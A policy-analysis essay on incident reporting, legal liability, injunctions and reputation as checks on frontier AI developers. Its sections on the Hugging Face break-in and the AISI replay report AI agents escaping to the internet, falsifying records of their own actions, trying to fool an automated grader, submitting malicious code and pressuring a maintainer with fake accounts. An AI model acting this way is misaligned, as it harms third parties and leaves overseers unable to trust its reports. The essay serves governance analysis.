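*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that Californian officials considered the break-in below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities. The officials' conclusion is understandable given the wording of the law, because the three categories that require harm don't cover a break-in that injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

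The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about tests was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and not deception. They were unsure whether the deception condition was met, and expected the condition about catastrophe to be the hardest to satisfy.

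Outside investigators later found that the agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained some successful small-scale falsification. OpenAI's report adds that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader and made little effort to mislead human reviewers, which leaves the legal question about deception open. These findings appeared on 26 August, but a 15-day deadline starting on 20 July would have ended on 4 August. A developer applying the law would therefore have had to judge its model's deceptiveness three weeks before the results were ready. Arnold and Llerena object to this order of events because reports are meant to produce that kind of information. They would require a report whenever an event was unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in a dangerous field, or showed that a safeguard had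 failed.

Europe's rules suit this case better because the code of practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and does not require an injury. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, did go on the market, so companies can disagree in good faith about what they must report to the regulator. One notification is also weak evidence that the European duty works. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

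### What outside investigators could see

GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after a notification. OpenAI arranged one itself by inviting METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, which sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 full transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. People could not read that much material in the time, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

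Even this brief investigation changed the accepted explanation. Early accounts said the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting them. They were worried about a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed their main motive. OpenAI's report suggests that a better target for prevention is the 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

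The investigation was much more limited than its findings might suggest. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and nearly all the transcripts came from the week of 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier misbehaviour in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although METR states that, apart from exceptions it marks, nothing important to METR's conclusions was lost. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that, while drafting and editing, it considered that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, but it stands by its findings.

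As a result, the public has only OpenAI's own account of how it handled the warnings between 26 May and 20 July, when most of the avoidable delay occurred. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents, so outsiders cannot tell how much those instructions contributed.

### When the findings concern last season's model

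A thorough investigation may end after the developer has released a successor. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. It published its account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), in October, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

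The institute partly made up for the delay by replaying the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they more often said that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Replaying an incident on each new model is one of the few ways to keep using its evidence after a record reset, because it measures what has changed. Investigators can do this only if someone has kept the logs, instructions and a working copy of the environment.

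### A report is not a repair

Finding a flaw may not lead to a lasting fix. OpenAI repaired the known weakness in its test environment on 5 and 6 July, but the agents had found another by 8 July. The repair fixed one software flaw and did not change the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's later analysis, the model had grown more inclined during training to probe its surroundings, and had sometimes earned rewards for doing so. OpenAI finally stopped the problem by no longer using the model or anything derived from it.

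The gap between finding and fixing also appears, on a larger scale, in software flaws found by AI. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers. About 4% of the total were marked as fixed. At the same average pace, fixing the rest would take more than 22 times as long as the first 217 took, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

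That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Even so, AI has made flaws much easier to find, and the bottleneck is now the maintainers, many of them volunteers, who have to understand each report, write a correction and check that it breaks nothing else. More reports would not make them work faster, and could slow them down if many were trivial.

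### How aviation learns from near misses

American aviation built its system for sharing reports of near misses after a crash that such a system might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

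Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and warns the industry of hazards. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA cautions against using them to calculate how often something happens, since people choose whether to report. Voluntary reports from AI developers would have the same limitation, though they could still reveal a new kind of failure quickly.

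The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately from both the regulator and the manufacturer. The board relies on the manufacturer's engineers for technical help, much as METR relied on OpenAI's staff, but it chooses its own scope and can demand documents. American law also bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and a final one within a year if possible. The 37 days that OpenAI and METR took were respectable by that standard, but their investigation lacked independence and breadth.

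Even in aviation, an investigation can take too long to prevent a second accident. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Regulators sent pilots an emergency warning nine days later, but other 737 MAXs kept flying, and one crashed in Ethiopia 132 days after the first crash. The final report on the first crash came out in October 2019. It was still useful because airlines expected to fly the 737 MAX for decades. At the current pace of releases, about six newer leading models would come out during a year-long investigation of an AI model, though its findings about the company, such as who receives alerts and who can stop a test, might still apply.

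### Seven proposals and three objections

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, which amount to moving AI some way towards aviation's system:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, as well as after release.
3. Require an independent investigation when an incident or near miss is serious enough.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
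5. Specify which data developers have to keep.
6. Try out "safe harbours", legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

In the Hugging Face case, the first two recommendations would have helped most, because they would have started the deadline weeks before the break-in. Better identification of agents could have saved only the week it took after the break-in ended to find out whose agents they were. An independent investigation could have examined how the company handled its warnings. Only the last recommendation deals with the delay between finding a problem and fixing it. It is probably also the most expensive to enforce, because an agency would need staff who can judge whether a repair works.

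The AI industry's main objection is that broad duties would produce too many reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of leading AI developers, argues that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and early warnings, and that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing them. The volume could be large. OpenAI's review after the break-in covered millions of model runs, and if one run in ten thousand contained a near miss, every million runs would produce a hundred reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the burden, such as short notices with details to follow, periodic reports for less urgent events, and reports that combine many incidents without naming the company.

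The Hugging Face case weakens the argument for voluntary channels, because a company cannot share a warning that its own leaders have not understood. It also suggests that the reporting duty could be limited to a short list of observable events, such as an agent in an isolated environment reaching the internet. A junior engineer can confirm that in an afternoon, without deciding whether the model was deceptive or what the event implies about catastrophe. Such a list would produce far fewer reports than a duty to disclose everything strange.

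Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer observes that a candid report, which sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. After the break-in, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. OpenAI had hired outside experts to assist its lawyers in the investigation, an arrangement companies often use to keep working papers out of court. After Anthropic reported its own models' misconduct to the government, the White House task force publicly described the misconduct as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to investigate too closely.

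Aviation's compromise seems reasonable for AI near misses, where no victim needs compensation and information is more useful than punishment. It is harder to justify once someone has been harmed. Protection that depends on a short reporting deadline would also have been little use in the case of the visa applications, which Anthropic did not find for months, unless the deadline started when it found them.

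The last objection concerns secrecy. Reports can contain trade secrets and instructions for attackers, so regulators have good reasons to keep them confidential. But Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict officials from passing on what they learn about a company's internal use of its models, even though federal agencies may be the ones able to act on it. At the other extreme, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish full records of what their engineers asked and what the agents did. Other developers could use much less detail if they got it quickly. OpenAI reported the flaw behind the outage to the maker of the affected software on 6 July, a day after finding it, through a routine that the security industry has followed for years. Axios reported in September that AI developers had no formal process of this kind for incidents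 like the break-in.

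## Legal liability

Unlike incident reporting, liability carries a direct penalty, but only after a long procedure. A lawsuit begins when an injured person, or a relative, files a complaint, often months after the injury. The defendant normally responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if every allegation were true. If the judge denies the motion, the case moves to discovery, where each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. The parties then settle or go to trial, and the loser at trial can appeal, which commonly adds a year or more.

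### Garcia v. Character Technologies

One of the first lawsuits over a death linked to a chatbot lasted almost two years without reaching trial. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had since hired both founders. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* gives the filing date, and Tech Policy Press's case tracker lists the May 2025 ruling.

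| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 28 Feb 2024 | – |
| Garcia files the lawsuit | 22 Oct 2024 | 237 |
| Judge allows most claims to proceed | 21 May 2025 | 211 |
| Parties settle in principle | 7 Jan 2026 | 231 |
| Court dismisses the case for good | 15 Oct 2026 | 281 |

Delays in withdrawing medicines often came mostly from one stage, but here the four intervals were about equally long. Halving any one would have saved three to five months out of 32. The last interval is surprising because the hard part seemed to be over. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court closed the case in January and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute. In late February, the settlement was still pending and law firms were arguing over fees.

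Other developers learned very little from the case. Its main legal result was a May 2025 ruling in which the judge declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech organisation, notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The parties settled before any higher court had considered the question. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* reports that they did not disclose the terms, and KEYT adds that the defendants settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. Developers now know that such a claim can survive an early motion, but not which design choices a jury would have considered defective or what damages it would have awarded.

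### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind the platform, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, three days before the final dismissal. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company said that high costs, potential liabilities from litigation and dealings with regulators kept it from generating enough cash. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million and emphasises the cost of development.

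The business had other weaknesses too. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that it had no revenue when investors valued it at over $1 billion in March 2023, and that its founders and dozens of staff left for Google the following year. The lawsuits were therefore one cause among several, and the company has not said how much each contributed. Garcia and the other families had settled nine months before the bankruptcy, on secret terms, and Google was a party to the agreement, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that they went unpaid.

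Bankruptcy is a bigger problem for anyone whose claim is still open. Character.ai filed under Chapter 11, which lets an American business keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. Filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the business, and people with unsecured claims share whatever remains after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. If no other money came in, creditors with $50 million of claims would recover at most 40 cents on the dollar. Other buyers could add to that sum, and the court approved rules for an auction on 4 November, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company plans to close the platform if no suitable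 bid arrives. The platform was still open to users when the company filed, more than two and a half years after Setzer's death.

### The cases against OpenAI

A larger group of lawsuits concerns ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam that April. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that by 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge had agreed to coordinate 12 such suits and had paused them until a trial judge took over. Coordination avoids having a dozen judges rule separately on the same questions, but it delays the earliest cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' motion, which described eight of the suits, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

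By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 cases under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None had reached trial, and apparently none had a trial date. The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be strictly liable, meaning it must pay even if it was careful. OpenAI argues that it provides a service, in which case the families would have to prove negligence.

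Lawsuits against social media companies suggest how long this could take. *California cases to watch in 2026* lists the lead case in California's coordinated proceeding under a 2022 case number. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports March 2026 verdicts for young plaintiffs in California and New Mexico. At that pace, a first verdict against OpenAI would come in about 2029, before any appeal. The chatbot cases may go faster because the social media litigation tested similar arguments.

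The suits were still in their preliminary stages when OpenAI removed the model at the centre of the dispute from ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, an update from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the suits as arising from GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, within about two weeks of the coordination order. Those 21 months were an unusually long time for a model to stay available. GPT-5.5 stayed in ChatGPT for 174 days, less than the 211 days between the filing of Garcia's suit and the first important ruling.

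A judgment could still matter if newer models share the alleged fault. One newer suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with his son that spring, after GPT-4o had left the service. If the allegations are true, the danger remained after the model changed, and a ruling on how OpenAI designs and tests its chatbots would stay relevant much longer than a ruling on GPT-4o alone.

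State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. The eight states coordinated their suits and share outside lawyers, but the cases are separate, so nine state courts, including Florida's, now face many of the same questions.

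These suits can avoid the slowest part of attribution, because consumer-protection law often lets a state seek penalties for a misleading claim without proving that the product caused a particular injury. States can also file quickly. In October they filed complaints citing details of the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI had disclosed only seven weeks earlier, and Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. But the suits may still take years to resolve. A large group of states sued Meta over harm to young users in October 2023, and Meta settled with states in August 2026. At that pace, the October suits would last until August 2029.

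### How much a distant penalty deters

Defenders of liability can accept all these dates because their argument relies mainly on deterrence. If the prospect of damages prevents an injury, no court needs to act.

Developers have responded before any judgment. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025, ten weeks before it settled with Garcia, that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. Fortune (2025) reports that the company attributed the ban at least partly to scrutiny from regulators, so liability does not fully explain it. Both companies were also reacting to deaths that had already happened. It is harder to see whether fear of a lawsuit changed anything before the first death, because nobody sues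 over a harm that was prevented.

The earlier deterrence formula needs one addition, which is that a company cannot pay more than it has. For each harm that occurs,

deterrent = *p* × min(*H*, *A*) × e^(−*rT*),

where *H* is the harm, *A* the developer's assets, and *p*, *r* and *T* are the chance of liability, the discount rate and the delay, as before. Suppose a release causes $10 billion of harm. The developer has assets of $1 billion, a 50% chance of being held liable, a discount rate of 20% and five years before it must pay. The prospect of liability is then worth about $184 million to it today, under 2% of the harm.

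| Assumptions | Deterrent | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $184 million | 1.8% |
| Liability is certain | $368 million | 3.7% |
| Payment comes after one year | $409 million | 4.1% |
| Assets are $10 billion | $1.84 billion | 18% |
| All three changes | $8.19 billion | 82% |

Faster courts would help, but developers' lack of assets is a far bigger problem. A developer with less than $200 million in assets would lose money by spending that much on a precaution, even if the precaution were certain to prevent an otherwise certain harm, because it can't pay more in damages than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. Limited liability makes it worse, since shareholders can normally lose only what they invested.

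Leading developers have far more than $1 billion, so the limit affects them only when harms are much larger. But they could become less able to pay just when claimants need the money. Much of an AI company's value depends on expected future profit. Character.AI lost most of its value without a catastrophe, and a catastrophe could wipe out a developer's expected profit years before a court awarded any damages.

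The formula leaves out some things that strengthen deterrence, such as legal costs, bad publicity, criminal penalties and the developer's own wish not to hurt anyone. It also assumes that the people making decisions will still be at the company when it has to pay damages. Character.AI's founders had moved to Google before Garcia sued, although she named them personally as defendants.

It is also uncertain whether AI developers will be held liable, because courts have hardly begun to decide what duties they have, and to whom. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If that argument succeeds, liability will be a weaker deterrent against all harms from crimes that users commit with a model's help.

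### When regulation does better

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making companies pay for harm afterwards (liability) with making them follow safety rules beforehand (regulation). Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks of their activities and the cost of reducing them. It is also usually cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases where something has gone wrong. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm was widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace. Shavell concludes that society often needs both liability and regulation.

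On this analysis, liability works well when a model run by a wealthy company causes an ordinary injury to an identifiable user. The victim knows whom to sue, and the company has records of the conversation and can pay. Liability works much less well when an unknown criminal uses downloaded model weights in an attack, because nobody may ever establish which model the criminal used. The liable party's inability to pay for a catastrophe is a strong argument for setting rules in advance.

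It is harder to say whether knowledge favors liability or regulation. Developers know their models better than any agency does, but OpenAI's staff did not understand the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. The threat of damages at least gives a company a reason to investigate what it doesn't understand. A rule can require an investigation, but the agency then needs people who can tell a serious investigation from a formality.

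Supporters of remedies after harm also object that prior approval delays every release, including the safe ones. Suppose an agency holds up 100 releases at a cost of $20 million each, hoping to catch the one that would do $10 billion of harm. The delays cost $2 billion, so approval is worthwhile only if the agency has a better than one-in-five chance of catching the dangerous release. If that release would do only $500 million of harm, approval costs more than it saves even if the agency is certain to catch it. People who expect only modest harms have good reason to prefer liability, at least against companies that can pay. The argument fails if one mistake could be catastrophic and the agency's tests are reasonably good.

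### Strict liability and damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil tries to extend liability to catastrophes by proposing strict liability for the harms that advanced AI systems cause. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the developer neglected some reasonable precaution. If nobody yet knows how to make a model safe, a developer that follows normal industry practice may owe nothing. Under strict liability it would have to pay anyway, so it would have a reason to look for new precautions or not release the model.

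Strict liability would remove the argument over reasonable care, which can take up much of discovery and trial. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the model caused the injury, which may be the hardest question in suicide cases. The change would probably raise the chance of liability more than it would shorten the delay.

Weil's second proposal is to award punitive damages, or payments beyond the victim's loss, when a modest harm reveals a risk of something far worse. Someone must still have suffered enough harm to sue. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which no company could pay for. The expected cost is $1 billion. If the same fault has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller injury first, the court would have to award $10 billion for that injury to make the developer bear the catastrophe's expected cost. If the developer has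 an even chance of being held liable and would pay five years later, the figure rises to $54 billion at a 20% discount rate.

This mechanism is attractive because the developer can be punished for the warning sign, before a catastrophe happens. It also works better when warnings are common. If the fault would cause an average of ten small injuries instead of a tenth of one, an award of $100 million per injury would be enough, before adjusting for delay and uncertainty.

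Existing American law leaves little room for such awards. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. Judges can give some weight to potential harm, but $10 billion for a $100,000 injury would be 100,000 times the compensation. California also requires proof of malice, oppression or fraud, a requirement Weil would remove. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, and an estimate wrong by a factor of a hundred would change the award by the same factor.

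The judgment-proof problem also applies here, because a company with $1 billion cannot pay a $10 billion award, whether for a warning or a disaster. Weil would therefore add compulsory insurance. Awards this large would also give companies another reason not to investigate too closely, a realistic danger given that the October complaints used OpenAI's disclosures.

The proposal would have had mixed results for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face had costs it could sue over, so a court could have considered what the agents might have done elsewhere. But the agents' first escape to the internet in May injured nobody, so nobody could have sued when intervention would have been most useful. Strict liability seems the more practical of Weil's two ideas, since the punitive damages would need new legislation and a much better way to estimate catastrophic risk.

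### Europe's withdrawn directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make AI lawsuits easier for claimants to win. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's output, though the company could have rebutted that presumption. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

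The directive would mainly have raised *p*, the chance of liability in the formula. Doubling *p* doubles the deterrent, whereas cutting the delay by a year at a 20% discount rate raises it by only 22%. Easier access to evidence would also have helped outsiders learn what went wrong, if the courts let them see it.

A revised Product Liability Directive will close part of the gap when it starts to apply to new products on 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product even if customers use it over the internet, which settles the question in Europe, though OpenAI and the families are still disputing it in California. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. But it compensates individuals only for certain losses, including death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. The withdrawn directive could also have helped with other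 claims, such as discrimination by a hiring system.

### Injunctions

A court can sometimes issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before an injury occurs. A judge can issue a temporary one while the case continues. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, fearing that her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that within days a judge ordered the company to keep it blocked and hand over the chat logs by 17 April. Her lawyer said the ruling had taken less than one business day.

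That case was easy to decide quickly because it concerned one account and a specific threat, and blocking the account cost OpenAI almost nothing. Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sought a much broader order on 12 November 2026, when they sued five developers in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

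If a judge granted such an order early in the case, it could take effect before the next training run, while an award of damages would probably come too late. But a temporary injunction would be hard to get, because the plaintiffs would normally have to show that they are likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than the order itself. They would also normally have to post security to compensate the companies if the order later proved wrong, and halting five frontier developers could cost far more than a non-profit can guarantee.

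A quick order also has to rest on the evidence available at the time. In the stalking case, the judge could consider a named person and a recent history of threats. A judge deciding whether to halt frontier development would have to rely on test results, expert forecasts and the executives' warnings, and the companies would dispute what this evidence implies about models that do not yet exist.

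## Reputation and safety ratings

A developer's reputation can suffer without a court ruling. Outsiders cannot directly see how careful a developer is, so they infer it from what the developer does. They trust it a little more if it delays a release because of a worrying test result, and less if they catch it hiding a fault. A developer that wants their trust later therefore has a reason to give up some profit now, even when nobody could sue it.

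### When a good name is worth protecting

Let *G* be the one-time gain from cutting a corner, *v* the yearly profit that comes from being trusted and *p* the chance that outsiders find out, with *T* and *r* the delay and the discount rate as before. If discovery destroys the trust for good, restraint pays only when

*G* < *p* × (*v*/*r*) × e^(−*rT*).

Suppose trust earns a developer $300 million a year, which is worth $1.5 billion today at a 20% discount rate. Skipping some tests would bring in $500 million, but there is an even chance that the developer would be found out and lose that trust. If discovery would come after one year, the expected loss is $614 million, so the developer runs the tests. If it would take three years, the expected loss is only $412 million, and the developer skips them.

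The condition is much harder to meet if the company expects the race between developers to be over soon. Suppose it thinks one company will have won in two years and nobody's reputation will matter afterwards. Even if outsiders are certain to find out at once, the company risks only two years of trust, worth about $495 million, which is slightly less than the gain. If they need a year to find out, it risks only $223 million. The gain may also be larger in a race. If winning is worth $100 billion and skipping the tests raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, *G* triples to $1.5 billion.

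Economists have studied the same problem among strangers on the internet. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses how far people cooperate when they can easily obtain new identities. In its basic game, a player who cheats a trusting partner gains one point immediately, but can lose one point in every later round if cooperation ends. Players cooperate only if the chance that any given round is their last is at most one half. A developer that thinks its next release will probably settle the race puts that chance above one half, so in this game it would not cooperate.

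### Why reputations fade

Even a patient company may not keep a good reputation for ever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that a player cannot indefinitely keep a reputation for acting against its own interest if outsiders observe its conduct imperfectly.

In their model, a long-lived company serves a series of customers, each of whom appears once. The company is either always careful or "normal", meaning careful only when that is profitable. Customers see a noisy signal of the company's care, such as whether an incident occurred. In the paper's main example, the company earns 2 if it is careful and trusted, 3 if it is careless and trusted, and 1 if it is careless and distrusted.

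Once customers are confident in a company, an incident changes their opinion very little. Suppose a careful company has an incident in 10% of years and a careless one in 30%. If customers are 50% sure that a company is careful, one incident reduces their confidence to 25%. If a long good record has made them 99% sure, the same incident reduces it only to 97%. A trusted company therefore loses almost nothing by relaxing a little. But it relaxes repeatedly, the incidents add up, and customers eventually learn whether it is careful.

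The theorem gives no date for this, and an earlier result that Cripps and colleagues discuss shows that in the early years a patient company can do nearly as well as if it had bound itself to be careful. The theorem also doesn't apply to precautions that pay for themselves, since a company would take those anyway. Reputations can also last if everyone sees every lapse, because a single lapse then reveals the company's type. A promise to publish test results by a certain date is therefore easier to enforce through reputation than a promise to be careful inside the company.

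Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need something that keeps renewing the uncertainty about a company's type. Changes at AI companies often renew this uncertainty, as when researchers leave, owners change or private firms go public. Customers give the company a reason to stay careful if they reassess it after each such change instead of relying on its record from five years ago.

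Reputation also depends on someone investigating developers. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) presents a game-theoretic model in which journalists can spend resources on doing so. In the model, accurate reporting restrains developers, but when journalists gain too little from it, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases. Good reporting also leads regulators to stop investing in their own checks.

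### Should a new model inherit its maker's record?

Friedman and Resnick's main concern was that people can abandon a bad name. If everyone treats newcomers well, a cheat can return under a new name and escape the consequences. The usual defence is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a record. This is unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does substantially better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. The solution is to change how people get identities, either by charging an entry fee or by giving each person one pseudonym that they can never replace.

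An AI company gives every model a new name, though it can't easily change its own. If customers judged each model only on its own record, a careless developer could escape a bad record by releasing a successor. If they distrusted every new model until it had built a good record, careful developers would be penalized too. Four weeks of restricted access, for example, would have taken up about a sixth of GPT-5.5's time in ChatGPT.

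A better rule would be to carry over the part of the record that concerns the company. Whether staff act on an alert, report problems candidly or finish their tests before a launch depends on management and habits that usually stay the same when the model changes. How often a model invents facts or misuses a tool may change with the next training run, so judging it requires new evidence. Bad records should also carry over more readily than good ones, because a company has more reason to drop a bad name than a good one. People can also leave a record behind by changing employers, as Character.AI's founders did.

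### What the two main indices measure

Ratings are supposed to spare each customer the work of assembling such a record. The two best known are the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades safety practices, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores how much companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the first. The numerical safety scores in the table come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

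| | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|
| Latest edition | July 2026 | December 2025 |
| Coverage | 9 companies, 37 indicators | 13 companies, 100 indicators |
| Scoring | Seven experts give grades from A to F | Researchers check each disclosure |
| Top score | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4 (C+) | IBM, 95 out of 100 |
| Other scores | OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 (both C) | Average 41 |
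| Lowest | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral (all F) | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| Months between editions | 5 to 8 | 7, then 19 |

At the current pace, Anthropic and OpenAI each release about three leading models between editions of the Safety Index. For the July edition, the panel considered evidence only up to 3 June, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the grades did not reflect that model's covert limits or suspension.

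The panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. About a week before the panel's evidence cutoff, OpenAI staff had seen an early warning of the Hugging Face break-in. The panel couldn't have known this, because it relied on public material and companies' survey answers. OpenAI may still have deserved first place, since competitors could have had similar secrets.

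Both indices mostly rate what companies publish and promise, along with some test results. Such ratings are quick to produce, but they can also go out of date quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July, the last of them five weeks after the Safety Index stopped collecting evidence. The Future of Life Institute itself warns that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

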